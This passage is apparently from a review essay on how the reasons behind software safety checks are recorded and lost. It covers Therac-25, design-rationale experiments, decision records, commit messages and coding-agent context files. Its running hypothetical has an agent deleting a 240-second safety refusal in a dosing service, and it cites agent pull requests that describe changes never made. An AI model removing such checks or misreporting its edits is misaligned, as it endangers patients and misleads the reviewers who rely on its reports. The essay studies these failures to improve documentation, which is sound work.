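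The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, its fuses blew and its breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students began practising on it. After hearing about the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist there, found that certain ways of editing the treatment settings triggered the fault. The error killed patients on the Therac-25, but it was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent protective circuits had kept the beam off each time.

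The hardware was therefore enforcing a safety constraint that the software did not, and a programmer could not have learned this by reading the software alone. When AECL reused the routines largely unchanged but without the circuits, they lost that protection. An agent could make the same mistake by copying a working function into a new service if the old service blocked dangerous inputs before they reached the function. Leveson and Turner warn that long use in one system does not make software safe in another, because safety belongs to the whole system.

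It is less clear that anyone had lost a rationale. AECL deliberately left out some of the hardware, but no evidence shows that its engineers once knew that the software depended on the circuits and then forgot. Probably nobody had ever known. A single programmer wrote the software over several years with very little documentation, and left the company in 1986. Leveson and Turner could not obtain detailed information about how AECL developed the software.

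AECL's 1983 safety analysis assigned a probability of one in a hundred billion to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" and gave no justification for the figure. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it explicitly excluded any that remained. A reader who saw the probability without knowing this would have badly misunderstood how safe the machine was.

Leveson and Turner argue against attributing the Therac-25 accidents to any single cause. AECL repeatedly told clinics that an overdose was impossible, and the machine displayed a message, "Malfunction 54", that the clinic's manuals did not explain. Correcting individual bugs did not make the device safe. Leveson and Turner advise developers to record the reasons for design decisions so that later changes do not undo them by accident. This advice is sensible, but the Therac-25 is weaker evidence for it than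 Debian or Ariane 5. Leveson's later retrospective, *The Therac-25*, adds that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. Maintainers of the main program therefore cannot safely assume that a backup is independent.

### Experiments with written reasons

Accident reports don't show how often missing reasons cause harm, because nobody investigates the changes that go well. They also encourage hindsight bias, since it is obvious after an accident which comment would have helped. Experiments can avoid both problems by giving the reasons to some people and not others, but researchers have run few of them. *Design rationale: Researching under uncertainty* (Burge, 2008) observed that many, if not most, rationale projects had received little or no empirical evaluation.

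Karsenty's 1996 study tested whether records of design rationale could help people reuse an earlier design. Karsenty gave designers documents that explained both the solution and the reasons for it, and the designers asked about those reasons and about possible alternatives. The documents answered 41% of the designers' questions. *Assessing the usability and efficiency of design rationale* (1997) describes the task as a mechanical engineering problem, but a later software paper describes the same study as maintenance of a nine-month-old software project, so it is unclear how directly the result applies to programmers. The 41% figure also doesn't show whether the designers would have made worse decisions without the documents, or whether the unanswered questions were important.

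*Is a Design Rationale Vital when Predicting Change Impact* (Bratthall, Johansson and Regnell, 2000) describes a controlled experiment on change impact analysis, the task of working out which parts of a system a proposed change will affect. The experiment tested the hypothesis that people would do this faster and more correctly if they could read why the architecture was built as it was. Access to the rationale improved both speed and correctness, but only some of the improvement was statistically significant.

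The rationale in that experiment was written after the design was finished, which suggests that a late record can still be useful to teams with old systems. The hospital in the dosing example could ask its engineer about the 240-second refusal today and write down her answer, provided she still works there and remembers the reason correctly.

A group led by Falessi tested decisions more directly in 2006 by asking fifty master's students to make design decisions after requirements changed, with or without a written rationale for the earlier decisions. The students made better decisions with the rationale, both individually and in teams, and took about as long as without it. However, students working on an unfamiliar exercise may depend on documents more than experienced maintainers who know their system.

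A later paper by the same group, Falessi and colleagues' *Value-Based Design Decision Rationale Documentation* (2008), proposes that designers record only the information a particular future use requires, instead of everything that might someday help. In their experiment, the usefulness of the same kind of information changed significantly with the reader's purpose. For example, someone replacing a design would need a list of rejected alternatives, but someone checking whether the design meets its requirements may have little use for it.

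This would make the capture problem smaller, but it is risky for safety rationale because the designers have to predict who will read the record and why. A hospital that wrote its note only for people maintaining the retry code might omit the 180-second assumption that the buyers of a new pump need. It makes sense to record that assumption whatever use the designers have in mind, because it takes one sentence to write and an error could kill a patient.

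Writing reasons down may also help the writer. In *Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture*, an experiment with ten experienced architects, those who used a method for capturing rationale during design outperformed a control group. Better rationale was strongly correlated with better designs. The sample was small, and the correlation could simply mean that good architects are good at explaining themselves. If the benefit is real, it eases the capture problem by giving designers their own reason to record rationale.

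Together, these experiments make it likely that written reasons help people understand and change a design, though how much they help varies with the task. The experiments do not measure whether maintainers who are given the reason for a safety check are less likely to delete it while it is still necessary, or more likely to remove it once it is obsolete.

### What practitioners report

Surveys suggest that programmers miss design rationale when it is absent, even though they often do not write it down. In a survey of practitioners with 81 valid responses, respondents considered it important to document design rationale and said they frequently used it to think through their own choices, but they also reported barriers to recording and using it. People who answer a survey about design rationale may care about it more than most, so the survey is stronger evidence of the barriers than of widespread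 enthusiasm.

LaToza and colleagues studied developers at Microsoft in 2006 through two surveys and eleven interviews. About two thirds of respondents said that understanding the rationale behind a piece of code was a serious problem. Developers put great effort into recovering such knowledge by exploring the code and interrupting their teammates, but they kept what they learned in memory, so the next person with the same question had to start again.

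That routine was wasteful, but it worked reasonably well as long as the teammates stayed. It also explains how a team could go years with poor documentation and few disasters.

### What safety standards require

Industries that build dangerous machines have rules for recording safety rationale. DO-178C, the 2011 standard for aircraft software, has specific rules for derived requirements, which developers introduce during design and cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement. Developers must state the reason for each one, reviewers must check that reason, and the people responsible for the safety of the whole system must assess the requirement.

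The 240-second refusal could well count as a derived requirement, because the hospital asked for safe dosing and the designers chose the delay. Under such a rule, a reviewer would have had to approve the explanation before the software went into use, and someone outside the programming team would have known about the delay.

Two other standards, IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for road vehicles, require an analysis of how a proposed modification could affect safety before it is made. In the dosing service, a request to simplify the retry code would need this analysis, however harmless it sounded. The requirement applies to the modification, so it still holds when an agent writes the code.

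The two kinds of duty work best together because an impact analysis is limited by the information the analyst has. Without the design note, an analyst could make the same mistake about the delay as the agent did, and the hospital would then have a signed document supporting that mistake.

NASA's systems engineering guidance comes closest to what the dosing service needed. It advises engineers to record with each requirement why it exists and what assumptions it depends on, and to keep this rationale up to date. Leveson's intent specifications share this idea and also link each assumption to the code that relies on it. The harder part is keeping the rationale current when the change happens outside the code, as it did with Ariane 5.

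## Repository studies of how much reasoning is written down

No regulator requires most software projects to record their reasons, so developers choose what to write down. Researchers studying public repositories have found that decision records are rare and that about half of commit messages give a reason for the change, or more under a looser definition of a reason.

### Nygard's decision record

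Michael Nygard proposed the architecture decision record in *Documenting Architecture Decisions*, a 2011 post on the website of the software company Cognitect. *Architecture Decision Record*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's site, credits him with the name but not with the older idea of keeping a decision log.

Nygard was concerned about the newcomer who finds a puzzling decision with no explanation. That person can accept or change it blindly, and either may turn out well. But a team becomes afraid to change anything if it accepts too many decisions it doesn't understand, and it may lose a property that no test covers yet if it reverses one.

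A record has five parts. The title is a short phrase. The context describes, in neutral language, the competing pressures on the decision. The decision is written in full sentences that begin "We will". The status is proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded. The consequences include the unwelcome ones. Nygard kept each record to a page or two, because nobody reads large documents or keeps them up to date. He stored the records in the repository with the code.

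Under Nygard's approach, a team that reverses a decision keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and writes a new one. Nygard thought it was still relevant to know what the decision had been. Code from the time of the old decision may survive for years, and its maintainers need the old reason to understand it. Parnas and Clements advised revising the documents themselves, which gives the reader a single current version. With Nygard's approach, an agent searching for a keyword could open the old record first and follow it without noticing that it had been superseded.

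Nygard's format has no heading for rejected alternatives. A later format, MADR, dates from 2017 and originally stood for Markdown Architectural Decision Records. The template on its site, *Markdown Any Decision Records*, has a section for the options considered, and optional sections for the pros and cons of each option and for how the team will check that the code follows the decision. The list of options can include "non-existence decisions", such as the dosing designers' decision not to number the commands.

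This invented record, for an online payment service, uses Nygard's headings and adds MADR's list of options:

```
12. Wait 35 days before erasing a closed account

STATUS
Accepted. Supersedes record 7 (erase at once).

CONTEXT
Thieves who steal a password sometimes close the account to hide
what they did. Owners usually notice when their monthly paper
statement arrives.

CONSIDERED OPTIONS
* Erase at once and email the owner
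    Bad, because the thief often controls the email account too
* Erase after 35 days
    Good, because the owner gets a statement first
    Bad, because we hold former customers' data for longer

DECISION
We will keep a closed account for 35 days and then erase it.

CONSEQUENCES
Owners can recover a stolen account. Customers who want their data
erased must wait. If statements become less frequent than monthly,
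35 days will be too short.
```

Whoever later moves the service to quarterly statements will need to know the assumption in the last sentence, but a team could fill in every heading that either format requires and still leave it out. The software architect Olaf Zimmermann, in *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (2022), suggests using MADR's optional final section to record assumptions and when to revisit the decision.

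Longer templates also make the capture problem worse. In *One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026), 33 software engineering students tried both formats, and Nygard's scored higher overall. The score combined how easily students could identify the parts of a record, how quickly they could write one, how objective they found the format and whether they would recommend it, so it mostly reflects the writer's experience. The experiment did not test whether a maintainer reading the record years later would make a better decision, which is where a list of rejected options should help.

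### How many projects keep decision records

Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023), in *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, searched GitHub and found 921 repositories with at least one architecture decision record. According to Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Buchgeher's team looked for Markdown files that contained the word "decision" and had a term such as "adr" or "design" in their path, then checked the results by hand.

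The search found records in 921 of GitHub's many millions of public repositories. Most public repositories are small or abandoned, and the search would have missed records in other formats, but adoption would still be low if the true number were ten times higher. About half of the 921 repositories had only one to five records, which Buchgeher and colleagues interpret as teams trying the practice without fully adopting it. However, the number of repositories with records rose every year.

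Garcia de Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Decision Records*, analysed 5,800 records from the same repositories, an average of about six per repository. Developers had created about 63% of the records with the status already set to "accepted" or an equivalent. Garcia de Santana Junior and colleagues object that this skips the deliberation a record should capture. Some of these records may still list the alternatives, but a team that writes a record after deciding can easily leave out arguments it has already settled.

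The same study found mostly small correlations between the use of decision records and quality measures such as how quickly a project resolves issues. This is only weak evidence against the records, because a maintainer who reads one and leaves a necessary safety check in place does not resolve issues any faster.

Records also move or disappear. To test automatic detection of violated decisions, Su and colleagues selected 1,235 record files from large, active projects in Buchgeher's January 2022 data. When they looked for the files again, in about 2025, only 980 were still at the same path. Some of the other 255 had probably only moved, but a comment pointing to the old path would no longer lead to the record.

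Even a team with many records may not have one for a particular check. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for commit messages designed for agents, argues that decision records cover choices such as which database to use, but miss the far more numerous small ones, such as how a module retries a failed request. The 240-second refusal is one of these small choices. Nygard's definition arguably includes it, since he wanted records of anything that affected a system's non-functional characteristics, including safety. But a programmer adding two lines to retry code is unlikely to think of them as architecture.

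### Reasons in commit messages and comments

A commit is a saved set of edits with a message from whoever made it, and a pull request contains one or more commits. Projects with no decision records may still have thousands of commit messages.

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Commit Message?*, labelled 1,597 commit messages by hand from five popular Java projects. On average, about 56% of a project's messages said both what had changed and why. Another 28% said only what had changed, 12% said only why, and the rest said neither. The share with both ranged from 42% to 82% across the projects. Tian and colleagues chose active projects where they expected some good messages, so a typical project may well do worse.

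They also accepted a link to an issue report as a reason, although the link might later stop working, and an edit whose purpose seemed obvious, such as correcting a typo. Among 252 messages they examined more closely that supposedly gave a reason, they recorded 49 instances of a reason left out because it seemed obvious, including 15 for restructured or tidied code. A commit that deleted the 240-second refusal with the message "Simplify retry code" could therefore have counted as well explained.

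A commit message can also state the objective of a change without explaining why the change was necessary. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) examined 277 cases of developers adapting skills, which are reusable packages of instructions for agents. The commit message gave an objective, such as supporting another platform, in 76.2% of cases, but explained why the change was necessary in only 15.2%.

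Prompting people for a reason seems to help. In *Improving the Quality of Commit Messages in Students' Projects* (2023), more than 80% of the commit messages students wrote in the official application gave no reason for the change. When students used a modified version that nudged them to explain their changes, 76% of messages included both the change and the reason for it.

The Linux kernel has long required contributors to explain their changes. In *Rationale Dataset and Analysis for the Commit Messages of the Linux Kernel*, Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2024) studied commit messages for the kernel's out-of-memory killer, which shuts down a program when the computer runs out of memory. They labelled 2,234 sentences from 366 commits between 2005 and 2022. In 98.9% of commits, at least one sentence contained a reason, and on average about 60% of the sentences in a message did.

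Dhaouadi and colleagues chose this component as a best case and counted even a single word such as "fix" or "cleanup" as a reason. Still, the proportion of sentences with reasons stayed fairly steady over the years, which suggests that a community can keep recording its reasons if it insists on doing so.

Their labels also show why reasons are hard to count. According to one message, "the reason this check was added" was to save unnecessary work when part of the program was absent. A maintainer wondering about an old check would want this sentence, but the researchers labelled it a supporting fact because it concerned a past change, not the current one.

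A reason can also be spread over several commits. *End-to-End Rationale Reconstruction* (2022), from the same line of research, follows five commits that changed the out-of-memory killer. The first two raised the priority of a program that was shutting down so it would release its memory sooner. The third reversed them because the higher priority conflicted with another kernel mechanism. The fourth moved memory reclaiming to a dedicated thread, and the fifth let other programs request the same service.

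The current code contains the thread but no trace of the abandoned approach. An agent looking for something simpler might suggest raising the priority again, and it could learn what went wrong only from the third commit. Git can show which commit last changed a line, but that is little help with lines that no longer exist. Even for a line that does exist, that commit may have changed only the spacing. An agent can search the full history, but it needs some reason to look.

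A comment beside the code is easier to notice, but it can become false when someone edits the code without updating it, or when something outside the software changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) gives indirect evidence of how often this happens. Of 475 merged pull requests from agents, 214 needed changes between submission and merging. Documentation gaps accounted for 29.0% of the revisions, and developers worked to make comments and other documentation match the agents' code. Someone caught these mismatches before merging, so they do not show how many outdated comments remain in the main code.

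### What agents write about their changes

Coding agents write longer commit messages than people. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that a typical message from Anthropic's Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same repositories and period.

A long message does not necessarily give a reason. Two studies looked for reasons directly, using a classifier that Tian and colleagues trained on their hand-labelled messages. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) applied it to the commits in 33,549 agent pull requests. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) retrained it and applied it to 2,823 messages from 675 security-related pull requests. The table shows the share of messages that gave both the change and a reason.

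| Agent | All kinds of work (Rahman and colleagues) | Security-related work (Rabbi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 68% | 69% |
| Cursor | 63% | 68% |
| Devin | 57% | 79% |
| GitHub Copilot | 41% | 71% |
| OpenAI Codex | 32% | 31% |

By this measure, some agents did better than the human average of 56% and others much worse, although the human figure comes from different projects. Security work may score higher because the reason for fixing a known weakness is obvious. Rabbi and colleagues also found these pull requests by searching for words such as "vulnerability", which favours requests that include an explanation. Both studies stop in August 2025, so the agents they cover are now well out of date.

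Agents' pull requests did not seem more likely to be accepted when they gave reasons for their changes. Codex had the highest acceptance rate in Rahman and colleagues' study despite having the fewest well-explained commits. In the security study, 37% of Devin's well-explained commits were in accepted pull requests, compared with 54% of its poorly explained ones. Reviewers left no comments on 90.6% of the pull requests in the larger study. Some may have read the code carefully and had nothing to add, but few asked in writing for a missing reason.

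### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Agents' pull request descriptions usually match their code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic score to compare descriptions with code in 23,247 agent pull requests and found serious mismatches in 1.7%. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the score missed nearly half of the mismatches people found in a test sample. The most common problem was a description of changes the agent had not made.

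Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents' commit messages matched the code slightly better than people's did, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. People were slightly better at summarising a whole pull request. To measure the match for a commit, they had another model write a message from the edited lines alone and compared the real message with it. A message that only restates the edit should score well on this measure, while one that mentions a pump's 180-second delay might score lower because that fact is not in the edited lines.

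Neither study tests whether the reason is true. As *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) points out, the edited lines show what changed but not fully why, so a model that has only those lines must infer the reason. A coding agent usually also has its user's request, which explains why the user wants the change but may not explain why the old code was there.

Suppose the agent in the dosing example had written, "Remove the 240-second wait because the retry code already waits ten seconds." This message would do well in all of these studies because it gives the change and a reason, matches the edit and accurately reports why the agent made it. But it is wrong about what the wait was for, and the next maintainer could read it and believe that someone had already looked into the wait's purpose.

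To find out how often this happens, researchers would need to compare the commit with the user's request, the agent's session and whatever the original designers knew. Public repositories rarely contain all of that.

### Reasons outside the repository

Developers often have reasons that they have not written down. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied how developers responded to CodeRabbit, an AI system that reviews pull requests. When developers disagreed with its suggestions, 23.7% of the time it was because they had deliberately chosen the imperfect code that CodeRabbit flagged. CodeRabbit could detect the flaw but not the trade-off behind it. Review threads may now contain some of those reasons, but the threads are on the hosting site and are not included in a downloaded copy of the repository's history.

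Reviewers sometimes don't record their reasons either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for the decision in 33.1% of rejected agent pull requests. In the security study, maintainers closed 38.8% of rejected pull requests without explanation. If a maintainer rejects an agent's proposal to remove a safety check without saying why, another agent can make the same proposal later.

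*Capturing Design Intent Before The Code* (Krijgsman, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and Maathuis, 2026) describes design reasons as scattered across conversations, meetings and chat logs. Studies of public repositories miss these and private design documents. They also miss most commercial software, where documentation may be better. Nogueira and colleagues cite interviews in the Brazilian software industry in which senior practitioners said they documented and reviewed their decisions, though without a systematic method.

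A missing record therefore does not prove there was no reason. The dosing service's repository would look the same if a programmer had picked 240 arbitrarily.

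## Instruction files for agents as a measured case of forgotten reasons

A repository's version history shows when people added or removed each instruction in its context file, which makes these files a good place to study what people do with rules whose reasons they may have forgotten. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found context files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories and in 59.6% of the 89 most popular. Whether the files improve agents' work is disputed, and *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) detected no gain in correctness in three Python repositories.

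Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* that context files grow because maintainers forget why an instruction is there and then do not dare to delete it. Chakrabarti calls this catastrophic remembering, after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills as it learns new ones.

### A model of why instructions pile up

Suppose a context file says "Run the tests one at a time." The engineer who added this knows that two tests write to the same temporary file, and can delete the instruction once someone fixes them. A maintainer who doesn't know the reason has to remove the instruction and see how the agent behaves. That test can mislead, because two instructions may do the same job, in which case removing either one is harmless but removing both causes failures. In the worst case, the maintainer would have to try every combination of instructions.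 The median file in Chakrabarti's data has 39 instructions, which makes 2^39 combinations, or about 550 billion.

The model is built on the deletion hazard, h(a), the probability that an instruction still present at age a is deleted at the next commit. Age is counted in commits that change the file. Chakrabarti assumes that maintainers delete an instruction only if they can still recover the reason for it and it turns out to be surplus, meaning that the file would work as well without it. The hazard is then roughly the product of two probabilities:

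```
h(a) ≈ r(a) × s(a)

r(a) = chance that the reason is still recoverable at age a
s(a) = chance that the instruction is surplus
```

Chakrabarti also assumes that each commit destroys the same proportion of the remaining reasons, so the fraction left after a commits is r(a) = e^(-ba), where b is the forgetting rate. Fitting this to public repositories gave b = 0.222. Since e^(-0.222) is about 0.80, each commit destroys about a fifth of the remaining reasons. Half are gone after ln 2 / 0.222, or about 3.1, commits.

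The same fit put the chance of being surplus at a constant 0.072. The hazard at age 1 is therefore 0.072 × 0.80, or 5.8%. An instruction stays in the file only if it escapes deletion at every commit, so its chance of lasting to age a is (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a)). These figures follow from the two fitted numbers:

| Age in commits | Deletion hazard | Share still in the file |
|---|---|---|
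| 1 | 5.8% | 94% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 87% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.08% | 75% |

The last column levels off at 74.5% because the hazard shrinks so quickly that old instructions are almost never deleted. If maintainers add ten instructions at every commit, they eventually delete about 2.5 per commit, and the file grows by about 7.5 per commit for as long as the project lasts. With a constant hazard of 5%, the file would stop growing at 200 instructions, because maintainers would then delete as many instructions as they added.

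The 74.5% figure is an extrapolation from fairly short histories. It also excludes an important case, when someone discards most of the file at once.

### Growth and rewrites in public repositories

Chakrabarti followed 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 repositories, using text similarity to recognise reworded instructions. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its lifetime, but some very fast-growing files raised that average considerably. The median file with more than one version grew by about 19%, and 26.6% of repositories with several versions lost instructions overall.

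Only 0.9% of the instructions contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". This surely undercounts reasons, because a keyword search would miss "Run the tests one at a time; they share a temporary file." Zarzycki used language models to read each statement in context and found that 74.0% of directives gave no reason, so about a quarter did. Zarzycki's repositories were also more popular. Still, only 10.8% of them cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their instructions, though such evidence is often the most useful thing to know about a safety rule.

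Maintainers removed 40,355 instructions individually or in small groups. They removed another 84,233, about two thirds of all removals, in rewrites, which Chakrabarti defines as commits that remove at least three quarters of a file's instructions. People seem to need a reason to delete one instruction but not to rewrite the whole file. In 52 files with a long enough history on both sides of a rewrite, the instruction count grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

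Some additions to the instruction files restated an instruction that the file had once contained. Of these, 60% restored one that a rewrite had removed, so those rewrites had probably discarded instructions that people still needed.

### Other explanations for the falling hazard

Instructions became less likely to be deleted as they aged, as the forgetting model predicts. Chakrabarti considered four other explanations, including that instructions mainly went out of date and that projects moved on to different concerns, but either of these would have made older instructions more likely to be deleted. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which makes sense if people remember their own reasons better.

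The number of deletions rose as files grew, although less than in proportion to file size. This counts against another possible explanation, that maintainers spread a fixed amount of pruning time over ever longer files, which should have kept the number of deletions level. The hazard of deletion also still fell with age after Chakrabarti controlled for file size.

The hardest explanation to rule out is that maintainers remove bad instructions early, leaving the good ones. Under Chakrabarti's main method, a statistical model of this process fitted the data much worse than forgetting did. Under a second method the two were closer, at 0.543 against 0.658 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. Nobody asked the maintainers what they remembered, and a maintainer with a perfect memory would also keep an instruction that had proved useful for twenty commits. The field data fit forgetting well but do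 not show that it was the cause.

### An experiment that supplied the reasons

To test the cause directly, Chakrabarti gave some AI maintainers the reasons and withheld them from others. The experiment used IFEval, a benchmark of writing instructions that a program can check, such as "use exactly four paragraphs". Chakrabarti hid these instructions and told the maintainer only the general task. In each round, another model wrote a response using the maintainer's current prompt, and a program checked the response against two of the hidden requirements. Failed checks produced vague complaints, for instance that the word count was off, without giving the correct count. A maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds then added or deleted instructions in the prompt.

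In one condition, maintainers attached a comment to each instruction they added. It recorded the failure that had prompted the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses earlier maintainers had already ruled out. Later maintainers could read the comments, but the model writing the responses could not. These are the results after 51 rounds on 184 tasks:

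| Condition | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments from a fixed pool | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments giving the reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

Excess size is how much larger the prompt was than the benchmark's hidden instructions, which averaged 2.2 per task. Without comments, maintainers ended up with three times as many instructions and met no more of the requirements.

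However, prompts of the right length often had the wrong content. The benchmark's own instructions met 85.6% of the requirements, almost twice as many as the equally short prompts that maintainers wrote with comments. The comments helped maintainers discard failed guesses much more than they helped them find the right ones.

Chakrabarti ran further control conditions for 15 rounds on 64 tasks, measuring excess size against a slightly stricter minimum. Excess size was 56.0% without comments, 12.7% with them, and 35.9% when maintainers wrote comments that their successors never saw. A good part of the benefit therefore came from reading the comments.

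The most worrying result for safety came from maintainers who read comments written for unrelated tasks. Their prompts were as short as the minimum, but met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements than those of maintainers who read their own comments. The irrelevant comments apparently left them just as willing to keep the prompt short, but made them worse at choosing what to keep. A false reason recorded for a safety check could do similar damage.

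In a single run, replacing the comments' fixed fields with a free-form narrative eliminated almost all of the reduction in size. Chakrabarti attributes this to such notes recording what maintainers had done but not how it turned out, so later maintainers kept building on guesses that had failed.

Using a more capable model did not solve the problem alone. Among three Claude models maintaining without comments, the weakest finished with an excess of 68% and the strongest with 572%. The strongest also gained the most from comments, which shortened its prompts and raised the share of requirements it met by 8.3 points. This comparison was also run only once.

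### A small test on real context files

Chakrabarti then took 11 real context files as they stood just before their maintainers rewrote them. A model read each project's history up to that point and wrote a comment explaining each instruction. Another model pruned each file with or without these comments. A coding agent then attempted 37 tasks based on later commits, and two other models judged how well it followed the instructions.

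| Version of the file | Average number of instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The maintainers' own rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

With comments, the pruning model deleted nearly three times as many instructions, and the agent followed the rest better. This is encouraging for old projects because the reasons came from the project's history rather than anyone's memory. But the improvement over leaving the file alone was only 2.1 points, from one round of pruning on 11 files.

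The scoring could also miss the loss of a safety instruction, because the judges counted only instructions that had survived the maintainers' own rewrite. If the maintainers had wrongly discarded one, the pruning model could have discarded it too without lowering its score.

### How far this carries over to safety checks

In Chakrabarti's studies, maintainers without reasons kept too much. The Debian maintainer Kurt Roeckx also lacked a reason, but he deleted a line that OpenSSL needed. Someone who has lost the reason for a line can't judge whether it is needed, so which mistake they make probably depends on the pressure to change it. An unnecessary line in a context file does a little harm to every task, but usually nobody complains about that particular line. Roeckx had tool warnings about two specific lines, and the agent in the dosing example had been asked to simplify the code. Agents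 may also lean towards keeping code, because models tend to avoid deletions when they edit.

The consequences of mistakes differ as well. Suppose that wrongly deleting a necessary check does 10,000 times as much harm as keeping an unnecessary one. Deletion is then worthwhile only if the chance that the check is still needed is below about 1 in 10,000. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, as they might be for a formatting instruction, deletion would be worthwhile at any chance below one half. A team that has forgotten why a safety check exists is therefore usually right to keep it while investigating, although in Chakrabarti's model the same caution would be the cause of the problem. Keeping the check still doesn't help if a slower pump has made it too weak.

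Feedback was also much faster in the experiment than it would be on a ward. A maintainer who deleted something necessary soon saw a complaint and could put it back. If someone deletes the 240-second refusal, months may pass before an acknowledgement is late enough to cause an overdose, and until then the lack of incidents looks like evidence that the check was unnecessary. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the experiment does not cover rarely triggered instructions.

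The rewrites may be the more important warning. When people are cautious about deleting a line, that caution protects a safety check only if they consider lines one at a time. A wholesale rewrite can drop the check without anyone deciding to delete it, much as maintainers discarded instructions that they later had to restore.

Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety-relevant instructions from automatic deletion. This is sensible, but somebody has to recognise which instructions are relevant to safety. "Wait 240 seconds between commands" does not mention a patient, and a maintainer who has lost the design note could easily mistake it for a performance setting.

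### Whether the files match the code

An instruction that stays in the file can still be wrong. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, compared 3,602 context files from 3,346 open-source projects with the code they describe. They looked at two kinds of statement: path claims, which name a file or folder (such as "API handlers live in `src/server/routes/`"), and dependency rules, which specify which parts of the code may use which others.

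A program extracted 41,090 claims about file and folder paths and looked for each path in the repository. It failed to find 5.3% of them, but many of these were examples or placeholders rather than real claims. After reviewing a sample of the missing paths, Ghimire and Damian estimated that 2.2% of all the claims were real errors, compared with 3.5% in the same projects' READMEs, the introductory files written for people. Slightly more than half of the errors had been there from the start.

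The others had gone stale when someone moved or deleted the file. Of the path claims that were correct when written, 2.6% went stale, and maintainers fixed 61% of these, most often in the same commit that changed the code. Those they didn't fix at once tended to stay wrong for months. Ghimire and Damian followed the typical claim for less than two months, so the study provides little evidence about a project's third or fourth year.

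Dependency rules were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian used a language model to turn rules into a form that a program could test, and one of them reviewed every result. They confirmed that existing code broke 33 of the 184 testable rules (18%) on the day someone wrote the rule. The true figure is probably higher, because the program missed a violation in 5 of 40 rules that seemed to hold. In most of the confirmed cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first context file. Almost none of the rules broken at the start held later.

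Some of these rules describe a goal that the code doesn't yet meet. One project told agents not to use a certain interface library because "we are actively removing it", though its code still used the library in 132 places. From that reason, an agent can understand why the code contradicts the rule. Another project banned a library from its business code, which already used it in 107 places.

A dependency rule can be a safety constraint. If the hospital's context file said that only the dosing module may use the pump's driver, the rule would forbid the urgent-dose button from sending commands straight to the pump. But if an old maintenance tool already used the driver directly, an agent reading the rule could not tell whether the tool was a deliberate exception, an oversight or something the team meant to replace. If the file also gave the safety reason for the rule, the agent could at least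 ask whether the tool can give a patient a dose.

Ghimire and Damian also checked whether agents broke the rules more often than people. They confirmed violations in 5 of 1,728 commits with visible signs of an agent's help and in 9 of the other 5,752. The rate was higher for agents, but with so few violations the difference could easily be due to chance.

### How often the files mention security or safety

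Most context files contain no security instructions. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) labelled 332 files by hand and found security instructions in 14.8%, compared with 75.9% for testing. Later counts are higher. Zarzycki estimated 28% after correcting for a language model that applied labels too often. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (Shanto, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found security sections in 36.3% of AGENTS.md files and 29.9% of CLAUDE.md files. Developers may be writing more about security than before, but the increase could also come from differences in how the studies chose repositories and labelled files.

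A file that mentions security may contain very little about it. For *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026), a security practitioner read 50 CLAUDE.md files in full and found 95 security rules, about two per file. Yan's definition is fairly broad and includes any rule whose violation could expose or alter data, interrupt a system or bypass a required approval.

Physical safety is harder to find in these figures. Chatlatanagulchai's and Shanto's teams used category lists with a heading for security but none for safety. They would probably have put a limit on how often a pump may receive commands under architecture or implementation details. Few popular open-source projects involve medical devices, so even an accurate count of their safety rules would be weak evidence about hospitals.

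Developers seem to keep security sections once they write them. Shanto and colleagues recorded 116 additions of security headings and 18 deletions, which fits the general pattern of growth. But a project may have separate files for different agents, and an agent that reads only one can miss a rule in another. Shanto and colleagues compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository, and 16.1% of the pairs gave guidance that could lead agents to act differently.

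## Controlled tests of what agents delete and what they keep

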